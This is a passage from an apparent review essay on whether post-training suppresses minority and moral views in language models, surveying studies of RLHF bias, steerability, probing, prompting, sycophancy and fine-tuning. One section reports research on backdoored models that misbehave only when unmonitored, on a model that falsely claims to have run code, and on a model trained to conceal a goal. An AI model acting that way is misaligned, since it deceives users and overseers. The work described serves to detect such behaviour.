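If the view appears in 0.26 per cent of answers, someone who asks 100 times has less than a one in four chance of seeing it. In theory, a second round of training that favours the view as much as the first disfavoured it would bring it back to 5 per cent.

No reward can raise a base probability of exactly zero, because zero times any number is still zero. But language models do not assign exact zeros in practice, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that training can lift an answer's probability from negligible to observable. The practical obstacle is that reward-based training usually samples a few answers per prompt and rewards the better ones, so it can't directly reward a view that never appears among them. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the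 developers supply the answers, but then the view may have come from them and not from the base model.

### From a slight majority to a rule

Rewards usually come from annotators who compare pairs of answers. In a standard model of their choices, the share who prefer answer A to answer B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. If 51 per cent prefer A, its reward is higher than B's by log(51/49), or 0.04.

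Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this split to show that a model trained to maximise the reward with no penalty gives answer A every time, even though 49 per cent voted for the other answer. With a penalty, the result depends on β. If the base model gave the two answers equally often, A's share is 51 per cent at β = 1, 69 per cent at β = 20 and 98 per cent at β = 100.

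How often the trained model expresses a view also depends on how often the base model does. If 49 per cent of annotators favour a view that the base model expresses 5 per cent of the time, the trained model at β = 1 expresses it in 4.8 per cent of its answers, because the formula multiplies the annotators' odds by the base model's. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, since it remains even when the reward reflects human preferences perfectly.

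Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the model favour each answer in the same proportion as the annotators do. Applied to all answers, the bonus made a small model write gibberish, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and it encouraged those too. They therefore applied it only to answers that were already reasonably probable in the base model, so it does not help minority views that the base model was unlikely to express. On their measure, the restricted bonus brought two models 29 and 41 per cent closer to the annotators' preferences.

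Disagreement can also disappear before training starts. Developers often collect several labels for an item and keep the one that most annotators chose. If a quarter of annotators hold a minority view and three random ones vote on each item, the minority wins about 16 items in 100, and it wins none if every annotator votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization" in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. Averaging numerical ratings instead weakens the minority's influence without removing it.

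Fazelpour and Fleisher argue for keeping the disagreement mainly because the outvoted annotators may know something the majority doesn't. Someone checking a model's output might notice a privacy risk because she knows of another dataset that would identify the people described. If her colleagues miss it, majority voting counts her warning as an error. When annotators label hate speech, those who best recognise an insult may be a small part of the pool. They add that this knowledge comes from experience and from working through it with others, so recruiting more people from the same group does not guarantee it.

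Disagreement among annotators is also evidence of how reliable the labels are. A dataset whose annotators split 51 to 49 deserves less confidence than one whose annotators all agree, but the two look the same when only majority labels are listed. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend keeping each annotator's label and also asking for reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes its judgments without revealing the vote, much as developers publish only majority labels. Keeping individual labels would be like publishing the vote count, and asking for reasons would be like publishing the dissents.

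They do not think every minority position deserves to be kept. Annotators' reasons help, because an annotator who argues badly can be given less weight. But somebody has to judge the arguments, and that person may share the majority's assumptions. It is also easier to justify keeping a minority view about a privacy risk, which others can check once an annotator points it out, than a moral view that most people reject after hearing the reasons. Preserving minority labels in a dataset affects a model only if its training uses them.

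### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when post-training favours one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions for an existing benchmark, and research students reviewed them. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values:

- accepting or questioning authority
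- individual choice or loyalty to the group
- predictability or flexibility
- achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term goals
- enjoyment or restraint

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. These are ordinary differences of outlook, and neither answer is a dissent from an accepted moral rule. This makes the experiment easier to interpret, because a model has no obvious safety reason to refuse to give either answer.

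The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. They held back all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on the favoured answers. They also trained Llama-3.1 using reinforcement learning from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict annotators' preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

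The default was the model's answer when each question was asked neutrally. To test steerability, the model was given one side as a principle to follow without exception, and then the other side in the same way. A question counted only if the model obeyed both times.

Before supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of the test questions. Afterwards it was steerable on 0.9 per cent, and it gave the favoured answer by default on practically all of them. The shift was just as strong on work and family questions, so the models had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

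The models lost much less when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. A language model rated the written answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When told to take the side that training had opposed, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after. It still leaned towards the requested view on average, although it almost never chose that view's answer from a list. The written test is more relevant for anyone who wants a model to argue a minority position.

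DPO can give a model a one-sided default without greatly reducing its steerability. At the weakest setting, GPT-4.1 mini took the favoured side by default almost every time, yet its steerability stayed above 80 per cent. At the strongest setting, steerability fell below 25 per cent.

Reinforcement learning gave less consistent results. The default moved further as β rose, from 52 per cent on the favoured side at β = 5 to 92 per cent at β = 1,000, roughly as the formula suggests. But steerability in written answers fell at every β, and some of the lowest scores came from the weakest reward pressure. At β = 10 the models also put only 13 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, so many had moved away from the required answer format. The formula predicts little change when the penalty is strong, so the training changed the models in ways that the formula does not describe.

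Another experiment simulated disagreement among annotators by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 per cent of the training questions, as if a quarter of the annotators held the other view. The reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on at least 83 per cent of the unseen questions in every case. At the highest β, the default reached 93 per cent on the majority's side, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it reached 70 per cent.

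Random reversals may exaggerate this. Real dissenters tend to disagree about particular subjects for particular reasons, and a reward model could learn that pattern, but it is reasonable to treat scattered reversals as mistakes.

### Can't or won't

Dierking and colleagues define a "can't" failure as one where the model cannot identify the answer that fits the requested side, and a "won't" failure as one where it can but gives its usual answer anyway. To tell these apart, they showed the model a description of one side and asked which of two answers matched it. They counted a question as recognised only if the model was right about both sides.

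Recognition in Llama-3.1 fell from 76 to 11 per cent, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller group of questions, steering failed even though recognition succeeded, which fits "won't". The researchers conclude that the loss of steerability is largely a matter of "can't".

Another possible explanation for the low score is that the models acquired a habit of choosing their trained answer, strong enough to override the wording of the question. A model that always chose that answer would score zero, while one that guessed independently about each side would be right about both 25 per cent of the time. The models' score of 11 per cent is closer to zero. If they have this habit, they could fail the test despite having the knowledge it is meant to measure.

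Recognition and steerability also recovered quickly. Starting from the final versions of Llama-3.1, the researchers trained only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on test questions, and they ended at 94 and 95 per cent respectively. The default stayed on the originally favoured side 90 per cent of the time, although in one of the twelve runs this fell to 35 per cent.

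The researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the model may have carried over a skill from one task to a closely related one. They also say the recovery does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. Both scores ended higher than before any of this training, which suggests the recognition questions taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

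A smaller experiment with American survey questions gives a further reason to doubt the causal link. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Training towards one group lowered Llama-3.1's steerability from 46 to 31 per cent but raised its recognition from 13 to 33 per cent, so worse recognition cannot explain the loss of steerability. The score of 13 per cent before training is surprisingly low for picking the answer that suits a very liberal Democrat, so the test probably underestimates how well a model can recognise a group's views.

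### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked inside a model instead of testing what it could do on request. She compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained as an assistant. Meta had not trained the Instruct version to favor a political party, and it tends to answer political questions by listing the arguments on each side.

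In earlier work, Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a direction in the Instruct model's internal states that separates Republican from Democratic tweets well. For the new study, she gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where their internal states fell along that direction.

The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253. The Instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The base model continued the Medicare opening by calling the plan a disaster for the American people, and it wrote about abortion as a right. The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and introduced abortion as a complex topic with arguments for and against. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

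Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. She read the tweets that activated each feature most and identified five features that tracked recognisable political content, including attacks on President Biden and progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 openings in the Instruct model.

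This change is smaller than it sounds, because the features were not very active in the base model. One of them responded to six openings there, and it is not a clean measure of political opinion, since some of those openings were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

To test cause and effect, Tam added individual features to each model's internal state while it wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing their purpose. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in the model but disconnected it from the model's writing.

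The evidence for the disconnection is better than the evidence that the structure is intact. Tam notes that the partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but adding a feature to an internal state shifts the score arithmetically, whatever the model has learned. Her earlier experiment is more informative because the Instruct model sometimes reversed its stance when she pushed it along the whole partisan direction. The direction could therefore still affect what the model wrote, so the connection was only weakened. By contrast, post-training made the same model easier to push on the moral concerns that Yu and colleagues studied.

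Tam acknowledges that she studied only one fairly small model and that others may behave differently. She also notes that she trained the probe only on the Instruct version, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. The fourfold narrowing shows that the two versions differ along this direction, but measuring how much of the difference is political would require a probe trained on the base model.

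The probe partly measures style. The Instruct model's average score was slightly on the Republican side, though its answers were balanced. Most of that score came from a constant that reflects the tweets used to build the dictionary. The feature that contributed most responds to numbered points and formal language, which Republican members of Congress happened to use more often. Tweets from the two main parties are also a poor sample of minority moral views, because a large part of the country supports each party.

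### Do the two results conflict?

The two results are compatible, because a model can represent a view internally that an instruction cannot elicit. Dierking and colleagues tested what a model does when told to take a side, but did not examine its internal states. Tam examined internal states, but did not ask the Instruct model to argue for a party. The models' training also differed. Dierking and colleagues trained theirs strongly towards one side of a single dimension, while Meta's training produced a general tendency towards balance.

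The quick recovery after recognition training fits Tam's account. If post-training had erased the opposing view, brief training in matching answers to descriptions probably would not have restored it on subjects that training never covered. But the prompt described each side and the questions were simple, so a model could pass by working out which answer sounds more cautious or more obedient, without having kept anyone's arguments for caution or obedience.

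*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) suggests how a model could lose access to something it can still do. It examines how models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers gradually stop using some valid routes to a solution. The researchers measured how probable each part of 1,530 correct solutions was early and late in training. The probability fell most at the first number, which commits the model to a route, and much less at later steps. When the researchers inserted the beginning of an alternative route into the model's own failed attempts, it completed 17.6 per cent of them correctly.

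Something similar may happen with opinions. The multiple-choice test in Dierking and colleagues' study depends entirely on the first word or word fragment of the answer, where the mathematics models lost most. The same models did better in written answers. The comparison is limited because a recovery of 17.6 per cent is modest, and because a program can check arithmetic but not whether an argument is faithful to the people who hold it.

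Researchers could test the connection directly by training probes on Llama-3.1 before and after Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training. If the probes separated the two sides equally well before and after, the models would have kept their representation of the two sides but lost access to it. If the later probes did worse, post-training would have damaged the representation too.

### Setting how often each view appears

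Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop reward training from driving a view out of the default. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear on questions where people reasonably disagree, and training adds a second penalty for departing from those shares. The best result then has the form

p(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−α) · t(s)^α

Here s is a perspective, p_R(s) is its share under ordinary reward training, and t(s) is its target share. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the second penalty gets stronger. If reward training has cut a perspective to 0.26 per cent and its target is 20 per cent, α = ½ raises its share to about 2.5 per cent and α = 1 raises it to the full 20. The researchers prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each perspective appears, so within a perspective the model still favours the answers that earn the highest reward.

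Two training runs tested a practical version by rewarding one side of one dimension and setting target shares on another. A language model judged the position of each answer. In both runs, the default moved to the rewarded side on the first dimension, and the answers on the second moved closer to the target shares but didn't match them.

The practical version checks the shares across all relevant questions together, so a model could meet a half-and-half target by always favouring the individual on questions about work and the group on questions about home. A user who asks about work would then see only one of the two views.

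Dierking and colleagues also leave it to later work to test whether their method preserves steerability, a model's ability to follow a view that the user specifies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from covering the range of views on a question and from matching how often people hold each view. Success at one does not establish success at the others. For example, a model could mention a minority view in the right share of its answers and still argue for it badly when asked.

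The developer also has to choose a target share for each view. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest balance when competing views are equally justified, and shares closer to actual support when there is a justified consensus. This rule is sensible for settled questions of fact but hard to apply to a moral view whose supporters say the consensus is unjustified. A developer applying it in 1896 would have had to decide whether the seven justices in the *Plessy* majority represented a justified consensus before deciding how much room to give Harlan's dissent.

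## Bringing minority views out by prompting

Users can look for minority views in a model by changing what they ask it, even though they can't change how it was trained. Someone interested in the case against eating meat could ask a model to list the main views on the subject, to argue as a vegan would, or to consider a vegan's reasons and then decide whether eating meat is wrong.

Asking for a list of views tests whether veganism is elicitable when the user has not named it. This is close to testing the default, because the model selects the views. But a model can list veganism even if it has learned little more than that vegans exist. Asking it to argue as a vegan tests steerability and requires much more detail. Asking for a fresh verdict tests whether the view can become the model's own answer, at least for one conversation, which is more like adopting a view than retrieving one. A changed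 verdict is evidence of what the model has kept only if the model wrote the reasons itself. None of the three requests directly tests whether a view is represented.

### Five models review a hundred books

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured how much of the range of human opinion language models cover. They used reviews of 100 books from Goodreads, a book-review website. The reviews express opinions about books, not moral views, but they are a large record of what people wrote before language models could have written it for them.

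For each book, software grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by content. One group, for example, contained remarks about how long the author takes to write a book. The researchers then sorted whole reviews into five groups per book, according to the mix of remarks in each review. A model covers a group if at least one of the model's reviews contributes to it.

Each model wrote 100 reviews per book in response to a plain request, another 100 at a higher temperature, and another 100 as a series of different people, using short descriptions called personas. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words:

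p_T(w) ∝ p(w)^(1/T)

Here p(w) is the model's probability for word w, and T is the temperature. If the model is choosing between two words, and the one that opens a minority answer has a 5 per cent chance, that chance falls to 1.5 per cent at T = 0.7, the plain setting in this study, and rises to 12 per cent at T = 1.5. At that higher temperature, a view that post-training had cut to 0.26 per cent would rise to about 1.9 per cent. But a high temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, including those that make no sense.

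| Model | Remarks covered: plain / high temperature / personas | Kinds of review covered: plain / high temperature / personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% / 52% / 66% | 36% / 41% / 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% / 77% / 98% | 29% / 29% / 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% / 76% / 92% | 32% / 36% / 38% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% / 84% / 76% | 43% / 52% / 40% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% / 74% / 69% | 38% / 45% / 44% |

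When prompted with personas, Gemini made almost every sort of remark that people had made, but it combined them into only about a third of the kinds of review. Human reviews that the researchers had held back covered 98 per cent. So a model can mention nearly everything that readers say about a book but hardly ever express the unusual combinations of opinions that some readers hold.

A remark also counts as covered if it appears just once. When Majer and colleagues compared how often each remark occurred, the rarer ones were still underrepresented, even in the models with high coverage. The star ratings show a similar loss. GPT-4.1 mini's personas averaged 3.48 stars, very close to the human average of 3.52, but their ratings were only about half as spread out, with too few strong opinions.

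Majer and colleagues found about 150,000 Goodreads reviews in a corpus that the OLMo developers used for training, and concluded that this was enough for the models to reproduce the variety of reviews. This is convincing for book reviewing in general but less so for any particular book, because the corpus had only 612 individual review pages for 77 of the 100 books, about eight each, plus whatever reviews appeared on the books' summary pages. The five categories of review are also coarse, and the results varied widely from book to book.

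### Summaries that leave people out

A model may omit a minority view even when the view is in the prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise public consultations, using 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions. The researchers scored the summaries with a small model trained on the ratings of 4,500 other people, who had each written an opinion and then judged how well a summary represented it.

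The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives, and asked each writer whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was 0.002 at most.

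These gaps are small, but the overall scores of all 18 models also fell within a range of only 0.07. The cause of the gaps is harder to establish. People who thought of themselves as a minority often wrote that they weren't sure what they thought, and a vague opinion is difficult to represent. The groups picked out by the two methods also overlapped by less than 10 per cent. The scoring model's ratings matched those of human raters only moderately, so it may have been worse at detecting unusual opinions in a summary than common ones.

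The models had every opinion in front of them, so poor memory can't explain the omissions. A model that leaves a minority view off a list may therefore still be able to argue for that view if asked.

### Speaking for a country or a group

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested how well models imitate whole countries in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They took 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people around the world about politics, religion and ethics, and asked eight models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. The score for a question is

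A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W is how far, on average, the model's estimates would have to move along the scale to match the survey. A perfect match scores 1.

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers scored an average of 0.812 against those of Chinese respondents. Telling the models to answer as someone from China raised the score to 0.836, closing about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. Writing the prompt in Chinese as well raised it to 0.859, so the two changes together closed a quarter of the gap. The results for Germany were similar. A prompt in Chinese may help because models learn what Chinese people think largely from Chinese text, so it makes those opinions easier to retrieve.

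The models scored best when they were also shown five real sets of survey answers from the country, but those answers add outside information, so the scores are weaker evidence of what the models already contained. National averages also hide minority views. A model could imitate the average German very well and still fail to reproduce what German vegans think. Few researchers have checked for this. Of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani classified by aim and by population, only four tested whether models cover the range of views, and none of those four looked within a particular country or social group.

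Prompts that name a social group have had mixed results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) studied the reward models that developers use in post-training. She described a group to them with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member, or a survey question with a member's answer. None of the three reliably brought the rewards closer to that group's opinions, and most models did better with no description. In a separate test of five of the models, such prompts made two more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

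Assistants may respond better to such prompts than these models did. The models were fairly small and mostly tested in 2024, and developers build reward models to score answers rather than to take on a role. The finding matters more for post-training, because a developer can't protect a minority's preferences just by telling a reward model like these whose preferences to apply.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) had more success by asking a model for several perspectives, based on age, gender and religion, and combining the answers. The combined answers were closer to real survey results than the model's direct answers, which tended to put too much weight on one option. The method helped on questions where no option had more than 60 per cent support, but made little difference where one option dominated and dissenters were fewest.

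### Asking a modern model to think like 1914

Many minority views belong to people who are now dead, and a modern model's training text covers what happened after they lost. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and had it continue in the same style. Software trained to estimate when prose was written placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty passages worked no better than showing it one. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period far more closely, though it wrote less coherently.

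The researchers then chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as the disease beriberi, which many writers blamed on a fungus. They turned each passage into a question and had models answer it. Experts considered 64 per cent of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914, but found this hard to judge and often disagreed. They found it easier to pick out the genuine passage from a set that also contained three models' answers. They chose the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10 per cent. They chose the answer from a smaller model, which Underwood and colleagues had fine-tuned on period text, 30 per cent of the time.

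Up to a fifth of some models' answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which a writer in 1914 could not have written without knowing what would later be discovered. Similarly, a suffragist in 1913 did not know that she was about to win. If the outcome shapes a model's version of her case, the model may leave out arguments that later embarrassed her movement and stress the ones that people now admire. Newer models may show less hindsight in their wording, but a more convincing period style would only make this selection harder to notice. Models trained on dated text avoid most of the problem but are less capable.

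### The minority's argument or a stereotype of it

Even a fluent answer may be a caricature that the model learned from a view's opponents. For example, a well-organised speech in a vegan's voice might be full of things that vegans rarely say.

A model can match overall opinion and still misrepresent the groups within a population. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer a certain option. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups wrong but still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

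A better check would compare the model's reasons with those in texts by the people who hold the view. Researchers could collect essays by vegans and, separately, descriptions of veganism by outsiders, and count how often each reason appears. The figures below are invented:

| Reason for being vegan | Vegans' essays | Outsiders' descriptions | Model's speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals suffer | 60% | 35% | 45% |
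| Climate | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Harm to slaughterhouse workers | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Personal purity | 5% | 50% | 35% |

The distance between two columns is half the sum of the differences between them. The model's speeches are 30 points from the vegans' essays but only 15 from the outsiders' descriptions, which suggests that the model learned the view mostly from outsiders. The model also never mentions slaughterhouse workers, a reason that only vegans give. An average quality rating for the speeches would hide both problems.

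The people who hold the view should also judge the result. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), 100 Americans rated statements about abortion that a language model had helped to produce. Fifty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally", and another 30 chose the next best rating, "excellently". This is encouraging because abortion is a moral question, but each statement was meant to represent about a fifth of the population, so a view held by one person in a hundred would not have had its own statement.

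*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes OvertonBench, a benchmark that gives small groups more weight. The benchmark sorts people's opinions on each of 60 questions into clusters. A judge model then predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each person would feel represented by an answer. The answer covers a cluster if its members' average predicted rating reaches a set threshold, and the final score is the share of clusters covered. A cluster of five people therefore counts as much as one of fifty. The judge model is the weak point, because in the deliberation study the ratings of general-purpose models never correlated with those of human judges above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a small minority, it would be safer to ask the members themselves.

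If vegans accept the model's speech as a fair statement of their case, someone who only wants to hear that case has little reason to care whether the model learned it from vegan texts. But the vegans' approval would not show that it did. Testing that hypothesis would still require comparing the model with one trained without those texts.

### When an argument changes the verdict

A model that argues well for a view on request may still reject it when asked for its own judgement. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied what changes that judgement. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model a persuasive argument for a different answer and asked again.

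Arguments for nearby positions worked best. When the new position was one or two points away, the models typically moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance towards it. At four points or more, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent. Differences in the quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, did not explain this. A minority view is often far from a model's default, so even good arguments for it will tend to move the model a smaller share of the way. On a small set of factual questions, distance had no consistent effect.

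In another experiment, three copies of the same model argued from assigned positions before the original model gave its final answer. The model therefore received only arguments that it could produce itself, which meets the condition that no outside text supplies the view. When one copy argued against the model's first answer and two supported it, the five more capable models became more confident in that answer on average. Their confidence did not fall even when two of the three copies argued against the answer, and three of the five models were most confident in this case.

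Wang and Koch allowed only one round of argument. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an experiment in which a committed minority steered a group of models' collective decision over repeated rounds, so persistence may sway a group when a single argument does not.

A model that changes its answer after being given an argument may have complied without being persuaded, as a person might go along with a group while privately disagreeing. Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o could change its answer without being given any reasons. When it was told that an answer had been its own earlier choice, it came to prefer that answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when the answer was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. Newer models were much less susceptible, at 12 to 42 per cent for an answer described as their own.

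Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of short cues in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In one task, models chose which of two groups of people to save from death after a user added a remark such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one of them. Across three sets of questions, such cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. An argument for a minority view would have to produce a larger shift before any of its effect could be credited to its reasons. A model's own account of what influenced it is not a reliable alternative, because some cues pushed models in the opposite direction to the one intended, and in 78 per cent of those cases the model identified the cue but reported that it had made no difference.

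Training a model to argue better does not solve the problem either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small Google model for good arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. It became more decisive, and reversing the order of the options changed its verdict half as often. But when the researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it still agreed with whoever told the story in 44 per cent of cases, down from 45 per cent before training. Such a model might side with a dissenter who tells the story, and then with the majority when the majority tells it.

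Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, and had scripted speakers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. In three of four models that gave in, the internal states still pointed to Spain, although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer, this was true of all four. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief, because a model could work out "Spain" from the question without being committed to an answer. Moral verdicts seldom depend on a single unstated fact, so the method would need adapting.

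A simpler test is to change the facts an argument depends on. Suppose a vegan's argument about suffering lowers a model's approval of eating caged hens from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. If its approval of eating mussels, which probably can't suffer, falls just as much, the model has most likely deferred to the speaker. If its approval of eating mussels hardly changes, the model was probably responding to the reasons in the argument.

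The arguments should come from real dissenters. Wang and Koch measured distance from the model's own answer, and a view far from that answer may still be common among people. But for 56 of their dilemmas, they drew on a dataset of 17,290 people's written responses, about 309 for each dilemma. Researchers could take the reasons given by the smallest group in each case and test whether those reasons change a model's verdict more than an equally long message that states the same conclusion without reasons.

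## Bringing minority views out by fine-tuning

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning can permanently change a model's default, but it makes the origin of a view harder to establish. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 200 vegan answers, and it then argues against eating meat. The training may have brought out a position the model had already learned from vegan writers, or it may have taught the model a new one. Donoway and colleagues point out that the usual measurements, including accuracy and the number of examples needed, do not cleanly separate these cases, because in both cases the model can improve with more data.

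Three tests can help.

1. Small data. A few examples should be enough to bring out a view the model already has, while teaching a new one should take more.

2. New cases. A model that learned veganism from vegan writers should need training only on food to object to leather and zoos as well, and it should give reasons that were not in the training examples.

3. No exposure. A model that never met the view in its training text should need more fine-tuning to reach the same standard.

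Each test can mislead if used alone. A single example can teach a model a lot if it settles which of several rules applies, and some early improvement comes only from learning the answer format, as Donoway and colleagues show with simplified models. A model may also extend a view to new cases by ordinary inference from the examples. The no-exposure test is the most informative because it includes a model that cannot be remembering the view, but it requires training that model from scratch.

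### Hidden behaviours and restricted training

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the small-data test to behaviours. The researchers made five copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each copy had a matching control without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the models, with 100 answers each time, and could not tell the copies from their controls.

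The researchers then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but let training adjust only 5 per cent of the trainable parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than its control. The gap closed when training could change too many parameters, because the controls then learned the behaviour as well. The small-data test therefore needs to limit how much each example can change the model, as well as the number of examples.

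The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model recommend hard drugs or lash out in anger. Training with only 5 per cent of the numbers adjustable produced 64 per cent of the effect of unrestricted training for false claims about code, and none of the effect for drugs and anger.

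One of their experiments involves something close to a minority moral view. Other researchers had trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to have a concern for animal welfare and not to disclose it. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned this copy on 200 examples of steering users towards vegan food, which it had rarely done before. It learned to do this more readily than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. But the copy had acquired its concern from recent, concentrated training, whereas vegan writing is a small part of a normal training corpus. The ordinary model was almost certainly trained on some vegan writing too, so the experiment compares a strong disposition with a weaker one.

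The same pattern appears with facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that a model learned the catalogue code for a medical term sooner if it had already partly associated the two. Codes are much simpler than moral arguments, though, and easy to check.

### From economics to criminal justice

Training on a narrow subject can change a model's opinions on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, answered in dry academic prose from a free-market point of view. They fine-tuned another copy on left-leaning answers to the same questions. Neither set mentioned parties or politicians. The first copy moved right on criminal justice and the environment, and the second moved left. Even 100 answers about music had a similar effect, with answers favouring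 country music moving the model right and answers favouring pop and hip-hop moving it left.

The economics answers did not discuss prisons, so the model must have learned earlier which views on crime tend to go with which views on markets. A prompting experiment supports this. When the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, its opinions shifted in the same direction, but less far. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out opinions that the training examples don't contain.

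However, fine-tuning brings out opinions that usually go together. An economist can favour free markets and also want far fewer people in prison, but a model trained on her economics would probably give her the typical conservative's views on crime. In the book reviews that Majer and colleagues studied, unusual combinations of opinions were also what models missed most often. A model may therefore misrepresent a dissenter whose views do not fit a familiar type.

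Part of the change after training was apparently that the model became more likely to say extreme things of any kind. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and a judge model scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones.

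Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to untrained questions almost at random. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their answers became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion, showed no clear shift to the left or right, and sometimes contradicted each other. To pass the new-cases test, a model's answers must fit the view it was trained on, not merely differ from its earlier answers.

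### Training a model to care about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals*, by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), reports the most direct experiment on a moral concern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had written in the style of policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. The paper gives several document totals, between 2,500 and 3,000. The documents described animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and reported that doing so led to better results in fields such as farming and city planning, without telling the reader to care about animals.

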